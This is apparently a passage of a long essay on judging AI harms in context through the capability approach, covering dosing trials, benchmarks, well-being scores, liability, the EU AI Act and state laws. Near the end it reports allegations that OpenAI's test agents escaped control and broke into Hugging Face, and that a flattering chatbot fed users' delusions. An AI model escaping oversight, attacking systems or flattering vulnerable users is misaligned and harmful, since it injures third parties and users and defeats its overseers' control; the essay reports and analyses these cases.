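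Random assignment removes the need for that assumption, because groups formed by chance will have similar tastes on average. The pharmacist could run such a trial with 400 parents. Half would get a chatbot that gives doses in milligrams, and half a chatbot that gives them in millilitres. Within each half, some parents would have only the usual cup, while the others would get a syringe and a short demonstration. She would then ask every parent to measure a dose of coloured water for a child of a given weight, and count how many came within 10% of the right amount. Because everyone has to try, choice plays little part in the results. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

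| Chatbot's answer | Cup only | Syringe and demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Milligrams | 50% | 85% |
| Millilitres | 80% | 88% |

Changing the chatbot's wording raises success by 30 percentage points among parents with a cup, but by only 3 points among those with a syringe. A developer who tested both versions in a well-equipped laboratory would have concluded that the wording hardly mattered. The pharmacist learns that either remedy alone achieves most of the improvement, so she can start with the wording, which costs almost nothing to change. In other cases neither remedy works alone, as with the voice interface and the clinic in the earlier health adviser example.

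The difference between the two gains is 27 points. With 100 parents in each group, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 11 to 43 points, so the trial is large enough to detect it. Detecting a difference half that size with the same confidence would take about four times as many parents, which is one reason to vary only the conversion factors that seem most important. Penda Health changed its software, coaching and feedback at once, so nobody could tell afterwards which had helped.

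To find out whether parents are better off than before, she would need two more groups that get a leaflet instead of a chatbot. She should also report results separately for parents who read poorly, since an overall result of 80% could include very few of them. A calm parent measuring coloured water may do better than the same parent at three in the morning with a crying child. By phoning parents after the next real fever, she could find out how many used the chatbot and what got in their way.

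When a trial is too slow or too intrusive, researchers can try a simulation. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) proposes one for policies on homelessness in Barcelona. Each simulated person has resources, personal characteristics, needs and values. Conversion factors set the probability that an action is possible, and needs and values determine which of the possible actions the person takes. For example, someone might badly need shelter but avoid social services because they care strongly about security. Unlike a survey, the simulation includes every option a person has but does not take, because the researchers wrote the options in. It is therefore only as accurate as their knowledge of what homeless people can do, which they hope to get from charities and from homeless people themselves.

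A list of a person's options doesn't show how much those options are worth to them. Fayard and colleagues' formula takes the person's own values into account, but they leave identifying those values and applying the formula to real data for future work.

The cheapest tests involve no real users. *HEARSAYBENCH* contains 400 invented requests for advice, based on human rights reports, from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious answer. In one, a doctoral student in the United States cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, and suggesting an emergency visa does not address the problem. On a five-point scale, all 15 models scored higher for understanding the situation than for giving advice the person could follow, by an average of 0.81 points. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for advice. Another AI model did the scoring, and on a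 sample of answers its scores closely matched those of people from the regions concerned. The benchmark measures model performance, so it can screen out models that give useless advice, but a high score doesn't establish that a real student would understand the advice or succeed in following it.

### Scoring AI by well-being

Some proposals from 2026 would judge AI by how well people's lives go. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They then define

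Return on Flourishing = change in flourishing ÷ resources invested

by analogy with a financial return. A company could use it to compare two ways of introducing AI into an office, and find that the one with the higher profit does more damage to its staff's health and friendships.

Flourishing mostly concerns the life a person has, whereas a capability assessment also covers the lives she could have had. A man who gives up a good salary to paint may get the same financial score as a man who loses his job to software, although only the first could have kept his income. Some of the indicators Ruan and colleagues suggest, such as access to health care, do measure opportunities. But they also want to combine surveys with data organisations already collect, and they admit that greater use of support services may mean that people are getting worse or that more of them can get help. The American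 health algorithm went wrong because it used spending to measure illness, and spending is ambiguous in a similar way.

A single score can also hide losses. Suppose a woman scores 5 out of 10 for both money and relationships, and an AI job-matching service takes her to 9 for money and 3 for relationships. Her average rises from 5 to 6. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Ruan and colleagues cite in support, tries to prevent this by using a geometric mean. For two scores this is the square root of their product, and hers would rise from 5 to about 5.2. The gain is smaller, but the service still appears to have improved her life. With a threshold of 4 for relationships, an assessor would see that she had fallen below it. Ruan and colleagues want safeguards of this sort, so the disagreement is partly about whether to publish the total at all. (The benchmark itself scores the answers of AI models,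 not the lives of their users.)

Their basic formula subtracts flourishing before an AI system arrives from flourishing afterwards, so a company could take credit for an economic recovery its system did not cause. They say they want to measure the difference the system itself makes, which requires a comparison group. They have not yet tested the method in the field and do not consider it ready for training AI systems.

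*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower proposal that fits the capability approach better. It argues that training on users' immediate approval produces models that flatter people, and that companies should offer at least one mode designed for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the model carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. When the model disagreed, it would have to give reasons, and the user could overrule it. Because the mode is optional, it gives people a choice they did not have before.

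One proposal is to judge an AI system by results such as progress towards goals and reduced regret. These are better evidence than a rating at the end of a chat, but regret, like satisfaction, depends on what a person has come to expect. A woman who has stopped hoping for a better job may not regret staying in her current one, so an assessor would also need to know whether she could have got a better job.

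### Vagueness, imposed values and individualism

Ratti and Graves consider the objection that "capability" may be as vague as principles such as autonomy and justice, which critics of AI ethics say are too vague to guide a developer, and that it brings more theory with it. Ratti and Graves reply that conversion factors give the developer something definite to look for. For example, a developer can find out whether a meal programme's patients have freezers more easily than whether the programme respects their autonomy.

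This reply works for finding problems but less well for deciding what to do about them. If the company can feed only 100 people, the approach gives no method for choosing between a patient who is very ill and one who is less ill but has no other source of healthy food. Ratti and Graves suggest that a threshold, such as one nutritious meal a day for everyone, could narrow the decision before anyone tries to maximise benefits. But someone still has to set the threshold, and Ratti and Graves concede that Nussbaum's thresholds are unclear. Jacobs also has no satisfying answer to the question of when a design has done enough.

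Rival methods have the same problem, since choosing between conflicting statistical measures of fairness takes the kind of judgement these methods were supposed to replace. An assessor can make a capability assessment precise enough for a particular case by setting the standard in advance. The pharmacist might require that 95% of parents overall, and 95% of those who read poorly, measure the dose correctly. The capability approach is her reason for using that test and for checking the parents who read poorly separately, but the 95% figure has to come from doctors and public debate about acceptable risk.

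Another complaint is that any list of capabilities imposes its author's values. Jacobs answers that Nussbaum's list is abstract and open to revision, so the people affected can decide what each item means for them. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit did something like this when they based in-depth interviews on the list and changed it in response to what they heard. Also, a capability is an option, so a therapy chatbot that makes it easier for a user to contact friends does not force her to see them. If the chatbot tries to persuade her, Jacobs requires that it leave her other options open, that she know it is influencing her and how, and that the influence serve her own goals.

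The strength of this defence depends on the quality of the consultation. In *CARE*, the researchers selected the capabilities before the participants arrived, although they recommend that future users of the framework deliberate with local communities. But a company that uses no list and tests only accuracy and speed has also imposed its view of what matters, and it may never have to defend that decision. A reasonable compromise is to publish a list at the start, let the people affected add to it, and require a public reason for removing anything. Affiliation would then have been on the list for the women in the Indian villages even if nobody had asked them about it.

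Critics also object that an approach centred on individuals will miss harms to groups and institutions. Kimhur and Janssen reply that it is individualist only in holding that every person matters. It does not imply that only individuals exist, that individual behaviour explains society, or that private interests should come before collective ones. Bondi and colleagues add that what people can do depends largely on institutions, social practices and relations between groups, so studying capabilities means studying these too.

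Both replies are right about the theory, but an assessor who follows it can still miss the harm. Suppose a chatbot works much better in English than in a small local language. Every bilingual speaker who switches to English gets better answers, so a comparison of each user with and without the chatbot shows only gains. But if enough of them also stop using the local language with one another, their grandparents, who speak only that language, will have fewer people to talk to. Institutions can also be harmed this way. Each reader who gets the local news from a chatbot saves the price of a newspaper, but if enough readers do this, the paper may close and leave nobody to report on the town council.

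The losses in both examples fall on individuals, so the capability approach can explain why they matter. To detect these losses, researchers would have to assign the chatbot to some villages and not others, rather than to individuals, and include people who never use it. They would also have to wait for years, because languages and newspapers disappear slowly.

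## Who is responsible when system and setting cause a harm together

If an assessor counts the measuring cup among the causes of an overdose, the fever-syrup chatbot's developer can use that as an excuse, arguing that the chatbot's answers were correct and the parents misread the cup. AI companies can make the same argument whenever a harm depends partly on a user's reading skill, a nurse's workload or a slow appeals office. These conditions tend to be worst for the poorest people, so assessing harm in context could shift the blame onto those least able to prevent the harm.

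Assessing the model alone also gives developers an excuse. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the idea of safety as a property of models persists because it would be convenient. A company would be liable only if its model broke a safety guarantee. Once the model had passed its tests, the company could ignore what happened in the clinic or the courtroom. Assessing the model in its setting detects those harms, but does not settle who is responsible for them.

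### Why a shared cause does not settle responsibility

In the invented trial of the fever-syrup chatbot, 50% of parents measured the right dose when the chatbot answered in milligrams and they had only the usual cup. When it answered in millilitres and they had a syringe, 88% did. If a court wanted to divide the 38-point difference between the chatbot's wording and the cup, each one's share would depend on which the court imagined fixing first.

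| Order of repairs | Points due to the wording | Points due to the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Wording first, then cup | 30 | 8 |
| Cup first, then wording | 3 | 35 |

The developer would prefer the second row and the cup's manufacturer the first, and both rows are arithmetically correct. The court could average them, which gives 16.5 points to the wording and 21.5 to the cup, but this is only a convention for dividing the total and doesn't establish who should have acted.

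The same problem arises without AI. If a driver speeds through a junction where the council has left the traffic lights broken, it may take both faults to cause a crash, and neither party can excuse itself by blaming the other. Similarly, a user's circumstances contribute to almost every harm from AI, so their contribution alone is not a defence. We need some further reason to hold a particular party responsible.

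### Foreseeability, control, profit and cost

One such reason is that a party could have foreseen the harm. A developer who knows that the cups measure millilitres and still gives doses in milligrams has less excuse than one who couldn't have known. But a company that never watches a parent pour syrup will foresee very little, so the standard has to be what a careful developer would have found out. Foreseeing a harm isn't enough to make a party responsible, since everyone who makes email software can foresee fraud, and few people think they should stop making it.

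Responsibility also depends on control. At Penda Health in Nairobi, only the clinics could coach their officers to write notes during the visit, while making the alerts appear faster was a job for the software's engineers, so each group could reasonably answer for its own part. A party can also give up control, as a developer does by publishing a model's weights. It would be odd if that reduced its responsibility for a danger it knew about at the time, so responsibility should depend on the control the party had when it made the decision.

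Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers should morally bear some of the social costs of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones, but add that the law has no tool to enforce this. Profit is a better reason to make a company pay for harm than to make it prevent the harm, since the richest party may be badly placed to act. Basing responsibility on profit would also excuse a charity that gave away a carelessly made product.

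Economists and lawyers often favour holding the "least cost avoider" responsible, meaning the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Suppose 100,000 parents use the chatbot each year. Rewording its answers costs the developer $20,000 and prevents 30,000 wrong doses, or 67 cents each. Giving every parent a syringe and a demonstration costs the pharmacy $200,000 and prevents 35,000, or $5.71 each. The developer should go first. Once it has, the syringes and demonstrations prevent only another 8,000 wrong doses, at $25 each. That may still be a good use of money when the patients are small children, so the pharmacy isn't free of responsibility just because the developer's remedy was cheaper.

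The principle that whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should do so can, if applied strictly, put the burden on the victim. A hospital may be able to patch its computers for less than it would cost a developer to make a model harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor want to require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, which follows the principle, but they admit that defences outside the model place a great burden on everyone else. For example, realistic images no longer prove that something happened, so we all have to change how we judge them. It may be fairest for one party to take the precaution and another to pay for it. A levy on developers could fund the hospital's patches.

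### Resources, skills or society

A problem often has several possible remedies. Suppose a woman who reads poorly can't renew her benefits through a chatbot. In London and Heidari's terms, someone could add to her resources (x) by giving her a version that speaks, improve her characteristics (c) by teaching her to read better, or change her social conditions (s) by reopening the service counter. London and Heidari say that choosing among these remedies, or combining them, will always be an ethical question, and their framework does not answer it.

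The choice largely determines who has to act. A developer can add speech, a school can teach reading, and the benefits office can reopen its counter. She may need a year of lessons, but her rent is due this month. Even if the lessons are the best remedy in the long run, someone has to provide speech or a clerk until she finishes them.

A developer's duty to design for people with few conversion factors is strongest when nobody who later deploys or uses the system can make up for the omission. When a soap dispenser couldn't detect darker skin, for example, only its manufacturer could have fixed the sensor. The duty is also stronger when people cannot avoid the system, or when failure could push them below a capability threshold. A benefits chatbot that works badly for people who read poorly is therefore a greater wrong than a music app with the same flaw. A developer that can't reasonably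 serve some group can at least tell buyers, so that a benefits office can keep its counter open.

Deployers should be responsible for conditions they can see and change, such as the lighting in an eye clinic or the time an official has to check each case. They usually know more than the developer about the people affected. But a small clinic may not have the money to act on what it knows, and then the duty passes to whoever funds it.

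Governments are responsible for roads, schools and hospitals, and for needs that no company can meet at a profit. If adapting a health adviser to a new language costs $5 million, it costs 10 cents a person for a language with 50 million speakers and $100 a person for one with 50,000. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that developing countries can benefit without building the largest models, but that they must adapt AI to local languages and institutions, not just import it. A government that buys an English-language adviser for a population that mostly speaks another language can't blame the developer for the result. Market demand also won't correct the outcome London and Heidari warn of, in which a mass-market product helps a great many people who were already well off while those who most need help get nothing.

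### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives separate duties to *providers*, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, and *deployers*, who use one in their work. Its most detailed rules concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess benefit claims or estimate whether someone will reoffend.

A provider's duties depend on the system's *intended purpose*, the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. A provider could therefore try to reduce its responsibility by describing the purpose narrowly. The Act limits this by also making providers consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. Suppose the instructions for a fraud-detection system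 require an official to examine every flagged claim. If the provider knows that agencies usually allow two minutes per claim, it can foresee that officials will approve flags without examining the claims.

Under the Act, a provider reducing risks must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use. It must also consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups. In the capability approach, these are conversion factors. But providers are responsible only for risks they can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying adequate technical information, so a provider doesn't have to fix a country's appeals system.

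Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign its oversight to people with enough training and authority to do it. A deployer becomes a provider, and takes on a provider's duties, if it gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. For example, a benefits office does this when it turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for deciding claims.

Some deployers must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. They have to describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints. For the two imaginary welfare agencies with the same algorithm, the assessments would show that one agency phones the people the algorithm flags and the other stops their payments.

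This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens applicants with AI doesn't have to make the assessment. The Act requires the assessment to cover which of people's rights are at risk, but not what they will be able to do afterwards. An assessment made before a chatbot is first used might not cover a claimant who slowly becomes dependent on it.

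The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately, because their providers can't list every use. All these providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce risks, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents, among other duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. So the EU assesses some dangers in the model and others in the system and its use.

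Most of the rules on use are not yet in force. Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, reports that the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, and the amendments rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes.

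| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including the rights assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also gives the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Developers of general-purpose models already have duties in force, but most duties of the hospitals, employers and agencies that use high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

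The Act relies on fines and does not compensate victims. Victims can instead seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer whose defective product injures someone owes no less because a third party also contributed, but a court may reduce the award if the injured person was at fault. The chatbot's developer could not reduce what it owes by blaming the cup's manufacturer, but it could try to do so by blaming the parents. The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, so it offers little help to a job applicant rejected by faulty software.

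### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

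SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A material contribution is enough, so a developer cannot avoid this definition by showing that an attacker or a badly protected hospital also played a part.

But neither law would have helped the patients whom the eye-screening system in Thailand sent to another clinic. SB 53 places no duties on deployers, and harms that affect people one at a time rarely reach its threshold. Its duty to report a loss of control applies only if somebody is killed or injured, so that duty would not have required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Older laws on discrimination, negligence and consumer protection still apply to many of the harms that SB 53 leaves out.

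### California's case against OpenAI

California used two such laws when it sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, removed safeguards from its experimental models, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

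Foreseeability in this sense doesn't require anyone to have predicted which company the agents would attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27. Those before July would be strong evidence that the company should have expected another; later ones would not, but they would still bear on whether OpenAI misled the public.

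OpenAI's reply that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge could count against the company, because the attack was easier to foresee if the laboratories had identified the problem before July. The reply could still help OpenAI argue that it took as much care as its competitors, although a whole industry can be careless. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also told Boone (2026) that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

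The court may never rule on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition (unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices) and of creating a public nuisance (interfering with rights that a community shares). A judge could find OpenAI's statements about safety misleading without ruling on foreseeability.

California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which directly applies the profit principle. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If each of a million misled customers counted as one, the total would be $5 billion. California also argues in its complaint that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe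 experiments, which is an objection to placing the cost on whoever can defend against the harm most cheaply.

Responsibility is easy to assign here in one respect, because OpenAI controlled the models, their tools and the place where it tested them, so it has no user to blame. It will be harder to assign in the lawsuits about ChatGPT. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and harmed children. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* that Florida alleges the company knowingly released and aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks.

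In such cases a company can predict that some users will be at risk, even though nobody could predict which ones. If one user in 10,000 is in a state where a flattering chatbot could feed a delusion, a service with 500 million users has 50,000 of them. The company can point to a user's age, illness or loneliness, which may well have contributed to the harm, but only the company is in a position to see the risk across the whole service.

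### Whose choice?

In its 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) makes a broader claim about responsibility, arguing that development depends less on what AI can do than on the choices people make about it. UNDP asks governments to promote AI that works alongside people, steer innovation towards human needs, and invest in education and health. The report's best example is radiology. Ten years ago many people expected AI to replace radiologists, but demand for them is as high as ever.

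The evidence from clinics and courts supports the general claim, since the same system had different results depending on what managers, judges and nurses did with it. The UNDP's survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries is weaker support because it recorded what people expected rather than what happened. Of those surveyed, 61% expected AI to augment jobs and 51% expected it to automate them, with many expecting both.

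*The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises a 2026 article in *Development and Change* by Juan Grigera, who studies technological change at King's College London. Grigera credits the UNDP with rejecting the idea that technology decides the future, but he objects to its use of "we". A worker dismissed by an algorithm, or a civilian in a war where AI picks the targets, took no part in the choice. He analysed the UNDP's wording and found that AI is the grammatical subject about twice a page, while the companies that design, finance and govern it are mentioned only in passing, if at all.

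Those companies are few. According to figures the UNDP itself cites, one company makes 92% of the chips that train AI and three providers hold 67% of cloud computing. Grigera adds that fewer than 20 corporations have produced almost every notable model since 2014. Workers in poorer countries label most of the training data for a small share of the money, and London and Heidari mention this as a possible case of exploitation.

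Grigera also questions the term "augmentation", which the UNDP favours. An architect who tests designs with generative software gains discretion, but a council officer who now approves software-written replies to residents instead of writing them herself loses it, though her output may rise. He attributes the demand for radiologists to staff shortages and limits on training places, not to AI creating work. If he is right, the example shows that AI has not replaced radiologists, but it does not show that anyone made good choices.

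The UNDP acknowledges that only a few people hold power over AI, and that everyone else must often take or leave the terms they are offered. It also devotes a chapter to power. UNDP's *Where the AI arc bends* explains that people exercise choice through institutions, incentives and investment, and raises the question of whose needs come first. This identifies where people make decisions, but not who can overrule whom. The UNDP hopes to align what is socially desirable with what is profitable, but says less about what to do when the two conflict.

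Ownership figures don't show who made a particular decision. A company that makes nearly all the chips can charge a high price for them, but a benefits office's managers decide whether to keep its counter. Grigera's argument can assign responsibility only with evidence of how owners influence particular decisions, for instance through contracts, prices or default settings. He does not assume that owners always get their way. In his conference abstract *General Purpose, Specific Consequences*, he criticises the assumption that employers who use AI to control workers succeed in wearing down their resistance.

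### Power as a conversion factor

Capability theorists already count class, discrimination and public policy as social conversion factors, so they can describe much of what worries Grigera. A comparison of what people can do shows that the council officer has less control over her work and that a claimant with no counter to go to has fewer ways to renew his benefits.

A list of conversion factors treats a monopoly much like a bad road, as one more condition that stands between a person and what she wants to do. But unlike a bad road, a monopoly profits someone. To determine who is responsible, an assessor has to ask who keeps the condition in place and who gains from it, and the list doesn't include those questions.

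Power that nobody has used yet is even harder to include. Suppose hospitals in two towns rely on the same translation service. One hospital has a long contract with a fixed price. The other's supplier can raise the price or withdraw the service at any time, but has never done either. Patients in both towns can talk to their doctors equally well, so their capabilities today are the same. London and Heidari's two conditions do not cover this unused power either.

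The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the second supplier dominates the hospital. In his view, people are unfree when someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen considers a disabled woman in three situations. In the first, nobody helps her and she can't leave her house. In the second, helpers choose to assist her, so she can go out whenever she wants. In the third, she has servants who must obey her. The capability approach singles out the first situation because it is the only one in which she is stuck at home, while Pettit's approach singles out the third because it is the only one in which she doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. Sen thinks both distinctions matter and that neither theory should replace the other.

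A capability theorist could partly accommodate Pettit's view by asking how secure an option is as well as whether it exists. This would identify a supplier that is likely to withdraw, but not one that almost certainly won't withdraw yet can win concessions from the hospital simply because both sides know it could. Capability theory therefore needs a separate account of domination to cover that kind of power. An assessor using such an account would also ask who could change the terms without the patients' consent, and what could stop them. In the second town, a contract like the first town's would greatly reduce the supplier's power, even though signing it would not immediately enable any patient to do anything new.
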